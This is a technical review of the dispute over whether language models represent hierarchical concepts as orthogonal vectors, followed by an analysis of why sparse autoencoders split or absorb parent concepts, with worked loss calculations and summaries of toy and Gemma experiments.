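In the first version of the paper, from June 2024, Park and colleagues estimated each vector from 80% of a synset's words and tested it on the other 20%. For most synsets, the average ratio on the test words was close to 1. The error bars covered 1.96 standard errors of this average, so they showed the uncertainty in the average rather than the variation among individual words. For the conference version, the team used a 70/30 split and plotted standard deviations instead. Both versions included random words from the vocabulary as a comparison, and in the conference version these scored close to 0, as the theory predicts.

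The first version tested orthogonality with heatmaps that had one row and one column per synset. One heatmap marked which synsets contain which others, and its pattern was clearly visible in a second heatmap, which showed the cosines between the synsets' vectors. A third showed the cosines between offsets, and the offset from parent to child was close to orthogonal to the offset from grandparent to parent. The paper treated this as confirmation of the theorem's other parts as well, which goes a little too far. Offsets that are orthogonal to one another can still have a component along the vector at the top of the hierarchy, and then they are not orthogonal to their parent vectors. The conference version tested this directly by plotting the cosine between parent and offset for each noun synset, and these cosines were also close to zero.

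### Nonsense categories in the same plots

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* used the original paper's code but replaced the animal categories. One set of word lists covered joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Another had five nonsense categories of roughly 100 unrelated words each, the first beginning with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". In the plots, the nonsense categories were separate from the rest of the vocabulary, formed simplices and seemed to be at right angles wherever the animal categories were.

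Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a longer critique in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), a blog post for ICLR. They also replaced Gemma's trained unembedding vectors with random ones, and the animal categories still produced pictures like those in Park's paper. They concluded that the paper's results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". Park's team had added several controls by that time, and they maintained their main claims in a conference talk the same month.

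The critics start from the fact that almost any two unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two random directions in *n* dimensions averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, which is 0.022 for Gemma-2B.

High dimension also explains why nonsense words form such neat groups. A whitened word vector has an average squared length of 2,048. If 100 words have nothing in common, the length of their mean is about √(2048/100), or 4.5. Each of the 100 words then scores about 4.5 along the direction of this mean, while the rest of the vocabulary scatters around zero with a standard deviation of 1. "Toaster" and "penguin" stand out because they helped to determine the direction. The paper's own illustrations have the same weakness, since the team drew them with vectors estimated from the very words in the picture. (One reader repeated the exercise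 with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. They formed simplices too, but closer to the centre than the animal categories, as one would expect if animal words have something in common besides.)

Held-out words provide a fairer test because they are not used to estimate a category's vector. For the conference version, Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, which effectively replaced every synset with a random word list of the same size. Held-out words scored close to 1 with the original vectors and close to 0 with the shuffled ones. The critics were right that the pictures are poor evidence, but the held-out scores show a difference between real categories and random word lists.

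The critics were right about simplices. Up to 2,048 vectors in general position are linearly independent, so the vectors for a handful of categories form a simplex whatever the categories contain. Kiho Park, the paper's first author, replied that the contribution was to give concept vectors a length, so that the words in each category should gather at its corner of the simplex. He acknowledged that the words scatter somewhat in practice.

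The same effect of fitting weakens one of the results the team added later. They took the difference between the vectors for "animal" and "plant", scaled it to length 1, and calculated how adding it to a final state would change the log odds between pairs of words. They did the same for two other pairs of parent concepts.

| Vector added | Change between the parents' words | Change between two child categories |
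|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages are as the theory predicts, but the vectors again came from the full word lists. Fitting alone would produce a change of about √(2 × 2048/50), or 9, between the words of two made-up lists of 50 words each, and lists of about 150 words would match the figure for plants and animals. The change for scientists and contestants is too large to come from fitting alone, unless the word vectors involved are unusually long. The spread in the last column is almost as large as the 0 ± 1.41 change in log odds that adding any unrelated vector of length 1 would produce for random word pairs. The odds of a mammal word against a reptile word therefore stay constant only on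 average, not for single pairs.

### Joy and sadness

The critics based a different objection on the emotion lists. They plotted joy words in the plane spanned by the vectors for sadness and for emotion in general. They expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, but the two appeared to be orthogonal. They argued that orthogonality under this method is not very informative if joy and sadness look as orthogonal as a parent and an offset.

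Park replied that the plot contained no vector for joy. He estimated vectors for joy and sadness from the critics' lists and found a cosine of 0.22 between them. The cosine between sadness and the difference *sadness* − *joy* was 0.68, an angle of 47 degrees. The angle would be 90 degrees for a parent and child, so joy and sadness do not have the geometry of a hierarchy.

The cosine of 0.22 is positive, so the vectors for these opposites do not point in opposite directions. The theory does not require them to. It treats joy and sadness as siblings under "emotion". A joy word is not a sadness word, so its ideal score on the sadness vector is zero. Any opposition should appear between the offsets, which are what remains of the two vectors after subtracting the emotion vector they share.

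Park's two cosines are almost enough to check this. They imply that the joy vector is about 0.88 times as long as the sadness vector. If the sadness vector has length 1, the dot product of the two is therefore about 0.2. Let *e* be the vector for emotion, and suppose that both offsets are orthogonal to it. Then

$$(\textit{sadness}-e)\cdot(\textit{joy}-e)=0.2-\|e\|^2$$

so the offsets point in opposing directions if the emotion vector is longer than about 0.45. Park did not give its length in his reply.

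The critics' practical concern was steering, which changes a model's output by adding vectors to its internal states. If joy and sadness lay on a single axis, adding one vector would produce more joy and subtracting it would produce more sadness. Under the causal inner product, subtracting the joy vector makes joy words less likely but does not favour sadness words. Given the positive cosine, sadness words should become slightly less likely too. Turning joy into sadness requires adding *sadness* − *joy*, which the theory also provides. Park's team also argued that some texts make both kinds of word more likely, so the two need not exclude each other. The objection is a fair warning to anyone who expects the negative of a concept vector to represent its opposite, but it does not count against the claim about parents and offsets.

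### The "blegg" example

The critics also tried to prove that made-up hierarchies satisfy the theorem. Their example has six tokens, *a* to *f*, in six dimensions, and it assumes that whitening has made their vectors orthogonal. Let each vector have length 1. The first three tokens are "bleggs" and the other three are "rubes". Among the bleggs, *a* is a "lant", *b* is a "nant" and *c* is a "blip". The critics set the vector for "blegg" to *a* + *b* + *c* and the vector for "lant" to *a*, and stated that "blegg" is orthogonal to the offset from "blegg" to "lant". With these vectors it is not:

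$$(a+b+c)\cdot\big(a-(a+b+c)\big)=1-3=-2$$

The cosine is −0.82, a long way from a right angle.

The error lies in the length of the parent's vector. In the 2024 theory, the dot product of a concept's vector with each of its words must equal the vector's squared length. For *a* + *b* + *c* the first number is 1 and the second is 3. For the mean of the three vectors, both are 1/3, and the right angle appears:

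$$\frac{a+b+c}{3}\cdot\left(a-\frac{a+b+c}{3}\right)=\frac13-\frac13=0$$

The repaired example supports the critics. All bleggs have the same score on the vector for "blegg" and all rubes score zero, so this arbitrary category meets the theory's conditions exactly. The result depends only on which list each of the six tokens is in.

The same result holds for other numbers of tokens. If *p* is the mean of the parent's word vectors and *c* the mean of the child's, then *p* · (*c* − *p*) is the average dot product of the child's word vectors with *p* minus the average for all the parent's word vectors. The offset *c* − *p* is therefore orthogonal to *p* whenever the child's words are, on average, as typical of the parent as the parent's words overall. This holds automatically for unrelated word vectors of similar length, because each contributes equally to *p*.

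Park and colleagues reached the same conclusion in an appendix to the conference version, using random vectors in place of words. Their shuffled baseline also supports it. When they estimated parent and child from complete word lists, the cosines between parent and offset were close to zero for both the original and the shuffled vectors, so that measurement cannot distinguish a semantic hierarchy from a list inside another list. The paper defines hierarchy as set inclusion, so one could answer that the bleggs are a hierarchy and that the theorem correctly applies to them. Park and colleagues acknowledged this reading but said they were interested in natural semantic hierarchy.

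### Why unrelated vectors miss the right angle

The critics gave two explanations, set inclusion and the near-orthogonality of random vectors, and treated them as one. They make different predictions. If a parent and a child are orthogonal to each other, the offset between them is not orthogonal to the parent, because it contains the parent with a minus sign:

$$\cos(c-p,\;p)=\frac{-\|p\|}{\sqrt{\|c\|^2+\|p\|^2}}$$

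For vectors of equal length, this cosine is −0.71, an angle of 135 degrees. The right angle in the theorem requires the parent and child vectors to satisfy *p* · *c* = ‖*p*‖², which two random vectors don't.

Park and colleagues tested whether high dimension alone explains the result by replacing each synset's parent with a randomly chosen synset. The cosines were then far from zero, so high dimension alone does not explain it. But a random parent, unlike the real one, usually shares few or no words with the child, and it usually has a different meaning from the real parent. This baseline therefore cannot rule out set inclusion as the explanation.

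For the same reason, the critics were too strict in requiring dot products between concept vectors to be clearly smaller than 1/√*n* to count as evidence. If the vectors were unrelated, the cosine between parent and offset would be near −0.71, so a value of 0.05 would already be informative.

The baseline does apply to other parts of the theorem. If everything is nearly orthogonal to everything else, then "animal" and *animal* − *plant* are both nearly orthogonal to *bird* − *mammal*. Two of the paper's three illustrations of hierarchical orthogonality show these relations, which on their own are little evidence of hierarchy.

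### What whitening does to related words

Golechha and colleagues attribute much of the effect to whitening, which they say makes almost everything almost orthogonal. This is true of a typical pair of words. If all word vectors had the same length after whitening, the average squared cosine over all pairs would be 1/2,048. But with 256,000 tokens, related words could still have much larger cosines with each other. If each word had a cosine of 0.3 with 100 others, those pairs would contribute only 7% of the sum of squared cosines.

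The heatmaps contain such groups. With Gemma's own vectors, sibling synsets such as mammal and bird had clearly positive cosines. After shuffling, siblings were close to orthogonal, and vectors were still similar only when one synset contained the other. So whitening preserves similarities in meaning that shuffling removes.

Park and colleagues also repeated the measurement without whitening, centring the vectors but measuring angles in the model's own coordinates, and the offsets were no longer orthogonal to the parents. Both sides would have predicted this, because the theorem only concerns the causal inner product, and the critics' argument from set inclusion applies only if the word vectors are nearly orthogonal to begin with.

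There is some independent evidence that the whitened coordinates are more meaningful. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes an autoencoder with two levels of latents, trained on a model's unembedding vectors, and reports that the latents had no coherent meaning without whitening. That judgement is based on reading the top words of latents for individual tokens, and some of the examples are less convincing than others. One latent for "Queen" responded most strongly to variants of "king", which seems meaningful. Still, if whitening mainly destroyed structure, we would expect the whitened vectors to give worse latents.

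### Shuffled words and separate samples

To separate the effect of meaning from that of set inclusion, Park and colleagues estimated each synset's vector from an independently drawn sample of 70% of its words, so some words in a child's sample were missing from its parent's. The cosines between parents and offsets stayed close to zero with Gemma's own vectors but dropped to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors. The results were similar for Gemma's verbs and for nouns in Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta.

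An extreme case shows why separate samples make a difference. Take nine mutually orthogonal word vectors of length 1, and estimate a parent from six of them and its child from the other three, using plain means. The squared lengths are 1/6 for the parent and 1/3 for the child. Their dot product is zero because they have no word in common, so the offset has a squared length of 1/2. Its cosine with the parent is

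$$\frac{0-\tfrac16}{\sqrt{\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac12}}\approx-0.58$$

If the child's three words had been among the parent's six, the cosine would have been exactly zero.

The samples in the experiment overlapped, so the expected effect is smaller. Let *r* be the size of the child's sample divided by the size of the parent's, and let *f* be the fraction of the child's sample that is also in the parent's. For unrelated words the cosine is

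$$\cos(c-p,\;p)=-\frac{(1-f)\sqrt r}{\sqrt{1+r-2fr}}$$

With independent draws of 70%, *f* is about 0.7. A child with 40% of its parent's words then has a cosine of −0.21, close to what Park and colleagues found after shuffling.

| Parent and child vectors | Cosine of offset and parent |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal to each other, equal lengths | −0.71 |
| Unrelated words, child's sample inside the parent's | 0 |
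| Unrelated words, separate samples of 6 and 3 | −0.58 |
| Unrelated words, independent 70% draws, child with 40% of the parent's words | −0.21 |

Gemma's own vectors do not show this drop, so set inclusion in the samples cannot explain why their cosines are near zero. This is the best evidence in the paper against the critics' account, and it was missing from the version they first criticised. Park conceded that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines.

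However, concepts can pass the test even if their words share little meaning. Suppose a component common to all the parent's words makes up 10% of each word's squared length, a component common to the child's words makes up another 10%, and the remaining 80% is unique to each word. Suppose also that the siblings' components cancel in the parent's average. With 100 words in the parent's sample and 40 in the child's, the cosine between parent and offset rises from −0.21 to −0.02, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in Park and colleagues' plots.

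The control thus mainly detects whether the words on a list have something in common, which the held-out scores had already shown. Once there are concept vectors, whitening and set inclusion are enough to produce the right angle, so the measured right angles confirm that the theory is consistent with the model but are not a separate discovery. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* takes a compatible position, that hierarchical geometry is real and robust but need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions.

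Neither side examined the word forms on the lists. The team had added plurals and capitalised forms, and they do not mention keeping the forms of a word together when they split the lists. "Tiger" could therefore help to estimate the vector for mammal while "tigers" served as a test word. Shuffling removes the similarity between the two forms along with every other similarity, so the shuffled baseline does not show how much of the result comes from word forms.

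As a rough calculation, suppose that each word has three variants on the list, each with a cosine of 0.5 to it, and has nothing in common with the other words. With a 70/30 split, a test word would have about two variants among the words used for the estimate and would score about 0.5 on average. Even if the variants were identical to it, the average would be only 0.68. Gemma's test words scored close to 1, so they must share more than their spelling. But in the experiment with independent 70% draws, variants with a cosine of 0.5 would be enough to halve the drop, from −0.21 to −0.11. Shuffling whole groups of word forms instead of single tokens would show how much of the remaining difference is due to the hierarchy.

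## Why sparse dictionaries replace a parent with its children: accounts from 2024 to 2026

If the 2024 theory holds exactly, each child's offset is at right angles to its parent. A sparse autoencoder trained on such vectors might split "animal" into its children because of that right angle, or it might do so at any angle. Park and colleagues leaned towards the geometric explanation. They wrote that researchers who train autoencoders hope to find latents for "animal", "mammal" and "bird", but that the vectors for these concepts are strongly co-linear and so may be hard to disentangle. They therefore suggested a dictionary with one column for "animal" and one for each child's offset.

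An autoencoder's architecture allows it to learn the parent and the offsets as its columns, although this remark treats the similarity of the vectors as the obstacle. Whether it does depends on the training loss, and a small example is enough to compare the options.

### Three children under the loss

Take the symmetrical example of the 2024 geometry, in which a parent of length 1 has three children, and the children's offsets also have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. Each animal token has one of the three child vectors, all equally often. Most tokens have nothing to do with animals and sit at the origin, so the autoencoder's bias can stay there too. (If every token were an animal, the bias could supply the parent vector for free, and three latents could then learn the bare offsets.)

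The table gives the squared error and total activation for several dictionaries, averaged over the animal tokens. For now, the activations are the ones that minimize the squared error, ignoring the penalty.

| Dictionary columns | Latents | Squared error | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and one offset | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| One child, and the average of the other two | 2 | 0.50 | 1.22 |
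| Three children | 3 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Parent and three offsets | 4 | 0 | 2 |

With one latent, the best column is the parent's direction. It captures the parent's component of each child but not the offset, which leaves an error of 1.

With two latents, the lowest possible error is 0.5. One pair of columns that reaches it consists of the vector for one child, say mammal, and the average of the other two children's vectors, which equals the parent vector minus half of mammal's offset. The second column has a cosine of 0.89 with the parent vector, and its top examples would be birds and fish, so a researcher might well label it "animal". But this latent does not fire on mammals, because the mammal latent already reconstructs them completely. This is absorption, and it appears here as soon as the dictionary has a second latent.

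The penalty on total activation favours absorption, in which the general latent does not fire on mammals. The general latent could keep its tilted direction and fire on mammals too, with the second latent supplying the rest. The error would still be 0.5, but the total activation would rise from 1.22 to 1.62. The more natural-looking pair, the parent's exact direction and one offset, has higher error and higher total activation than absorption.

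Two dictionaries reconstruct every animal exactly. One contains the three children and needs an activation of √2, or 1.41, per token, which adds 2.83λ to the loss. The other contains the parent and its offsets and needs an activation of 2, which adds 4λ. It also uses four latents instead of three, because activations cannot be negative and one offset therefore cannot serve as the reverse of another. The autoencoder can represent Park and colleagues' cleanly separated code, but with a higher loss.

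### Other lengths

The result does not depend on the lengths in the example. Let the parent have length *a* and each offset length *b*. A vector of length *L* that has a column to itself costs 2λ*L* − λ², as long as *L* is greater than λ. A parent latent alone therefore costs *b*² + 2λ*a* − λ² per animal token, because it misses the offset entirely. Replacing it with one latent per child costs 2λ√(*a*² + *b*²) − λ². The replacement lowers the loss if

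$$b^2 > 2\lambda\left(\sqrt{a^2+b^2}-a\right)$$

The left side is the error that the children remove, and the right side is the extra penalty for their longer vectors. The bracket equals *b*² divided by √(*a*² + *b*²) + *a*, so the condition simplifies to

$$\sqrt{a^2+b^2}+a > 2\lambda$$

Replacing the parent latent with its children lowers the loss whenever *a* is greater than λ. When *a* is smaller than λ, the parent latent never fires, so no value of λ prevents the split while keeping the parent latent active. For example, with *a* and *b* both 1 and λ at 0.5, the loss per animal token is 1.75 with the parent latent and 1.16 with the children.

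This assumes that the dictionary has spare latents. In a real dictionary, the latents used for mammals, birds and fish could reduce error elsewhere, so a narrow dictionary may keep a broad latent for a long time. The loss favours the split throughout, but the dictionary's width determines when it happens.

### Other angles

The right angle entered this calculation only through Pythagoras' theorem. If the parent and the offset meet at some other angle θ, the child's length is √(*a*² + *b*² + 2*ab* cos θ). By the triangle inequality, this is never more than *a* + *b*, and it equals *a* + *b* only if the two vectors point the same way. For a parent and an offset of length 1:

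| Angle between parent and offset | Activation, parent plus offset | Activation, child | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 60° | 2 | 1.73 | 0.27 |
| 90° | 2 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| 120° | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The L1 penalty favours whole children over parents and offsets at every angle except zero. The preference is stronger when the angle is obtuse, but there is no abrupt change at 90 degrees.

Some autoencoders have an L0 penalty, which counts the active latents regardless of how strongly they fire. A child latent counts as one and a parent with an offset counts as two, so using the child lowers the penalty whatever the angle between parent and offset, even zero. The TopK rule has a similar effect without a penalty, because it limits the number of active latents per token. Representing "mammal" with one latent instead of two leaves a latent free for another concept, which improves the token's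 reconstruction.

The nonsense categories from the dispute over WordNet would split just as easily. Three "bleggs" with mutually orthogonal vectors of length 1 have an average of length 0.58 and offsets of length 0.82. Representing one blegg as parent plus offset takes a total activation of 1.39, while giving it its own latent takes 1. So when an autoencoder splits "animal" into mammals, birds and fish, the split is no evidence about whether the model arranges animals in a meaningful hierarchy.

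### Concepts that merely occur together

Till's (2024) blog post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* gave the first detailed argument that the penalty causes splitting. The Anthropic team that discovered splitting had already conceded that an L1 penalty could produce latents for combinations of concepts. Till thought such combinations explained most of what the team had seen.

His basic case has three concepts and an autoencoder with three latents. Concepts 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, and concept 3 is rare. The autoencoder may learn one latent for concept 1 alone, one for concept 2 alone, and one for the two together, instead of one latent per concept. Tokens with both concepts then need one active latent instead of two, but this leaves no latent for concept 3, and a researcher studying the dictionary would not learn that it exists.

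How common the combination must be for a combined latent to replace the latent for concept 3 depends on λ. Suppose that the three vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, that λ is 0.1 and that concept 3 always occurs by itself. The combined latent lowers the loss by 0.107 on every token with both common concepts, while the missing latent raises it by 0.81 on every token with concept 3. The replacement therefore lowers the total loss if the combination is more than about eight times as common as concept 3. A smaller λ makes such replacements rarer, but Till doubted that any setting would avoid combined latents and still keep the code sparse.

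Extra width does not solve the problem either. If concepts 1 and 2 occur together in varying proportions, the autoencoder might use a fourth latent for a second mixture of them rather than for concept 3.

The same reasoning explains the many latents for "the". Suppose the model has separate directions for the word "the", for mathematical prose, for topology and for abstract algebra. A narrow dictionary might have a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, because this combination covers all the subfields and is therefore the most common. A wider one has room for "the" in topology and "the" in abstract algebra. The latents become more specific with width even though the model's directions never change, and they form clusters because they all contain the direction for "the". Once the combinations cover every context in which the word appears, the dictionary no longer needs a latent for "the"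 itself. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a post from the following month, investigated Till's question with synthetic data and found that sparse autoencoders learned such combinations.

Mathematical prose and the word "the" often occur without each other, so neither is the parent of the other. Splitting can therefore come from frequent co-occurrence alone. In the extreme case, nesting, the child never occurs without its parent, so a latent for the combination covers every occurrence of the child.

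Till proposed adding a term to the loss that penalises the absolute cosine between every pair of columns. If the model's own directions are close to orthogonal, this should favour them over combinations, which overlap when they share components. A commenter tried a related penalty on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828, and the number of active latents per token rose from about 17 to about 18. The penalty therefore did little harm to reconstruction or sparsity, but these measurements don't establish whether it removed any combinations.

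The three-child example shows a flaw in the proposal when it is applied to hierarchies. Each pair of children has a cosine of 0.25, for a total of 0.75. The parent is orthogonal to every offset, but each pair of offsets has a cosine of −0.5, so the absolute values total 1.5. The extra term would therefore push the autoencoder towards the children. When the offsets are long enough to match the 2024 theory's constants exactly, the children are orthogonal to one another and incur no extra penalty. The theorem establishes that the parent is orthogonal to its offsets, but orthogonality is not enough to single them out as the right columns.

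### Absorption in toy data and in Gemma

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) ran something close to a controlled experiment on the role of nesting. Their toy data had four concepts, represented by orthogonal unit vectors in 50 dimensions. Concept 0 was present in 25% of the inputs and the other three in 5% each. The autoencoder had four latents, and it recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently.

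The team then made concept 1 appear only together with concept 0, still in 5% of the inputs, and changed nothing else. The latent for concept 0 kept the correct column but stopped firing when concept 1 was present. The column for concept 1's latent became the sum of the two concepts' vectors. The latents for the other two concepts did not change.

The four vectors were orthogonal in both runs, so their geometry cannot explain the difference. A shortage of latents cannot explain it either. The L1 coefficient was only 0.00003, but absorption does not harm reconstruction, so any penalty above zero favors it. The team also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setup. Co-occurrence by chance had no such effect. In the first run, concepts 0 and 1 must have appeared together in about 1.25% of inputs, but the autoencoder had no spare latents and learned none for the combination.

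Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using a spelling hierarchy, because anyone can check which words belong under which letter. The word "short" always starts with S, so "short" is a child of "starts with S", although the relation doesn't involve meaning. The team prompted models with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word, and collected the activation vector at that word. Most of their experiments used Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma Scope autoencoders that Google DeepMind had released for it, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

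For comparison, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to labelled activation vectors, for each letter. The probes show that first-letter information is present and easy to read. For each letter, one or a few latents were clearly closer to the probe than the rest, but no autoencoder's latents classified first letters as well as the probes did.

In one layer 3 autoencoder, for example, latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1). But it does not fire on "short". Latent 1085 fires there instead, as it does on variants such as "SHORT". The column of latent 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other words, so it contributes a similar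 amount of the S direction.

The model relies on that contribution. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than setting any other latent to zero. After the team removed the S direction from the latent's column, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. A researcher monitoring latent 6510 would not have known that it missed this word.

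Absorption can also add very little to the total activation, as in the "short" example. If we treat the probe's direction as the parent and the rest of latent 1085's column as an orthogonal offset, a cosine of 0.12 means that the offset is about 8.3 times as long as the parent. If the parent has length 1, a separate parent latent would add 1 to the total activation. Including the parent in the child's column instead lengthens the child's vector from 8.27 to 8.33, so representing the letter S this way adds only 0.06, or about 6% as much.

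An autoencoder can split one concept into several latents and still score well on standard evaluations, as Shi and colleagues point out, so Chanin and colleagues devised separate measures for splitting and absorption. They count a letter as split if adding another latent to a small classifier improves its F1 score by more than 0.03. For example, one autoencoder had a latent for lowercase L and another for uppercase L. The team did not consider this a problem, because both latents are easy to find and together cover the letter.

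Absorption is harder to detect because the missing cases look arbitrary. The team looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's own latents fired. They counted such a word as absorbed if another latent was at least slightly aligned with the probe and had a clearly larger effect on the spelling than all the rest. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

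The absorption rate was higher in wider and in sparser autoencoders. The loss arithmetic predicts the effect of width, since more latents for individual words leave more gaps in the general ones. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder the team tested, including L1 and TopK versions trained on smaller Llama and Qwen models. In the TopK versions, the pressure toward absorption can only come from the limit on active latents.

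The rates probably understate the problem, since the measure misses cases in which several latents jointly represent the parent or the main latent fires too weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the first-letter information to a later token.

Adjusting the sparsity reduces one kind of error but increases another. In autoencoders with few active latents per token, the letter latents missed many words but rarely fired wrongly. In those with many active latents, they missed fewer words but fired wrongly more often. The best compromise was about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, though Chanin and colleagues warned against treating these ranges as optimal because the results varied by letter.

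*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) studied the number of active latents in BatchTopK autoencoders, which fix the average number per token across a batch. If the number is too low, latents mix correlated concepts because this improves reconstruction. If it is too high, the autoencoder finds other solutions that also mix them. By this analysis, most commonly used autoencoders have too few active latents, so some apparent splitting may come from a poor setting that researchers could correct. Absorption of nested concepts is harder to correct, since it appeared in Chanin and colleagues' toy data even with a dictionary of the right size and almost no sparsity penalty.

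### Why a nested pair is unstable

The examples so far compare particular dictionaries. Dorrell asked instead what must be true of any dictionary that has reached a local minimum of the L1 loss, where no small change improves it. His main condition relates the angle between two columns to the way their latents fire. For latents *j* and *k*, it requires

$$\min_{z_j=0}\frac{z_k}{\mathbb{E}[z_k]}-1\;\le\;-\cos\theta_{jk}\;\le\;\max_{z_j=0}\frac{z_k}{\mathbb{E}[z_k]}-1$$

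Here θ is the angle between the columns, E[*z_k*] is the average activation of latent *k* over all tokens, and the minimum and maximum are taken over the tokens where latent *j* is inactive. The full condition covers all latents at once and requires the negative cosines between column *j* and all the columns to lie in the convex hull of the scaled activations on those tokens (the smallest convex region containing those activations).

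Let *j* be a latent for "dog" and *k* a latent for "labrador" that is inactive whenever the dog latent is. The minimum and the maximum are then both −1, so the condition requires a cosine of exactly 1, which would make the two columns identical. At every other angle, including 90 degrees, the pair is unstable and cannot be part of an optimal dictionary.

A small change to the columns shows where the instability comes from. Tilt the labrador column slightly towards the dog column, by an amount ε. On every labrador token, the labrador latent now supplies a little of the dog direction, and the dog latent can fire less. For a labrador activation of *b*, the dog latent's activation falls by *b*ε. The labrador latent's activation rises by only about *b*ε cos θ, so the change saves

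$$b\,\varepsilon\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

in activation, which is positive unless the columns already coincide. If the labrador latent also fired on tokens without dogs, the tilt would add some "dog" to those tokens. The dog latent could not subtract it, because activations cannot be negative, and the resulting error would soon stop the tilt. With strict nesting there are no such tokens. The tilt continues until the dog latent no longer fires on labradors.

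Mutually exclusive categories do not have this problem. When the mammal latent is inactive, the bird latent can still take any value between zero and its maximum, so many angles satisfy the condition. One latent per category is stable if the columns are orthogonal and some tokens belong to none of the categories. It is stable at any angle if all of these latents are inactive on at least half of all tokens.

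In Dorrell's account, splitting and absorption are two ways of turning a hierarchy into exclusive categories. Splitting gives each child its own latent. Absorption gives some of the children their own latents and restricts the parent latent to everything else, like the latent for birds and fish in the three-child example.

A related condition covers concepts that have no latent yet. If the dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the dog column must tilt towards the labrador direction, even if the two are orthogonal in the model. A broad latent therefore need not point along the parent vector of the 2024 theory. It does in the three-child example, but only because the children are equally common and the pulls from their offsets cancel. In real text, some animals are much more common than others, and the column will tilt towards those.

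### A test on GPT-2

Dorrell checked the condition on an L1 autoencoder trained on the eighth block of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, using web text. As the theory predicts, among 3,700 latents that fired often enough, he found none that fired strictly within another in a way the condition forbids. He checked about 14 million pairs, and also found no violations in sets of up to 100 latents.

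The same autoencoder did violate the condition on some data it had not been trained on. Vectors from other layers produced more violations the further those layers were from the eighth block. English Wikipedia still produced none, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did, and the violating pairs tended to be hierarchical. On web text, for example, one latent fires on French loan words and another on a grammatical use of "as" or "like". On French Wikipedia the loan-word latent fires almost everywhere, including every time the grammatical latent does, so the two become parent and child. The columns and the encoder are the same in both cases, so the change in firing comes from the text.

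The violations show that a dictionary can fail the test, but passing it is weaker evidence than the 14 million pairs suggest. The condition depends on the extremes of the activations, so a single token can satisfy it. Suppose that a child latent fires on 1% of tokens with strength 1, so that its average activation is 0.01, and that its column is orthogonal to the parent's. The pair passes if the child fires once without its parent, at a strength of 0.01. Latents that are nested for practical purposes could easily pass because of one noisy token. The result fits the theory well, but it does not rule out near-hierarchies in trained autoencoders.

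Dorrell lists other limits. His conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary. They describe an ideal version of dictionary learning in which the activations can take their best values for each token. An autoencoder has to compute the activations in one step, and different encoders may add their own constraints. He tested the conditions only on pairs and on samples of larger sets. He also leaves open whether networks represent concepts as sums of sparse directions, an assumption built into the toy examples in this debate.

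### What is left for the geometry

The geometry therefore does not cause splitting in the sense that Park and colleagues' remark suggests. Chanin and colleagues kept the vectors fixed and produced absorption by nesting one concept in another. In the loss calculation, the reduction in loss remains when the concepts stay nested and the angle changes. Given enough latents, nested firing and a pressure towards sparsity are sufficient to cause splitting, and Till's combinations show that strict nesting is not necessary.

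The geometry still determines which columns the autoencoder learns, since each child latent's column is the sum of the parent vector and that child's offset, scaled to length 1.

The geometry also affects whether an encoder can split a parent into its children. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can pick out a child only if such a boundary separates that child from everything else. The exact condition, given by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, is that the convex hull of the child's examples must not touch the convex hull of all the other examples. If siblings sit at the corners of a simplex, as in the 2024 theory, each corner lies outside the hull of the rest, so a single latent can separate each sibling from the others.

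Absorption makes a different demand, since the general latent has to cover the other siblings while excluding the absorbed child. If mammals sat in the middle of the other animals, any convex region that covered birds, fish and reptiles would include the mammals too. Even several latents that must all fire together could not leave them out. Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting is no universal remedy when a child has to be separated from the rest of its parent. For broad categories this may seldom matter in practice, because even the nonsense categories formed a simplex. (Real categories are clouds of points, however, and clouds can overlap where their centres do not.)

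The right angle between the parent and the offset most clearly affects how much absorption reduces the sparsity penalty. For the word "short", whose offset is 8.3 times as long as the parent, including the orthogonal parent in the child's column adds only 6% as much to the penalty as a separate parent latent would. If the offset were at 60 degrees to the parent, it would add 54% as much. A specific concept with a long orthogonal offset can thus absorb its parent with almost no increase in the penalty.

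The theorem also predicts that every child contains the same amount of its parent's direction. If so, an absorbing latent should supply as much of that direction as the general latent supplies on other tokens. Latent 1085 supplies roughly that much on "short". This is only one word, and layer 3 is far from the final layer, for which Park and colleagues proved the theorem. The same comparison could be made for every absorbed word in Chanin and colleagues' data.

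## Dictionaries built to represent parents and children together, 2025 to 2026

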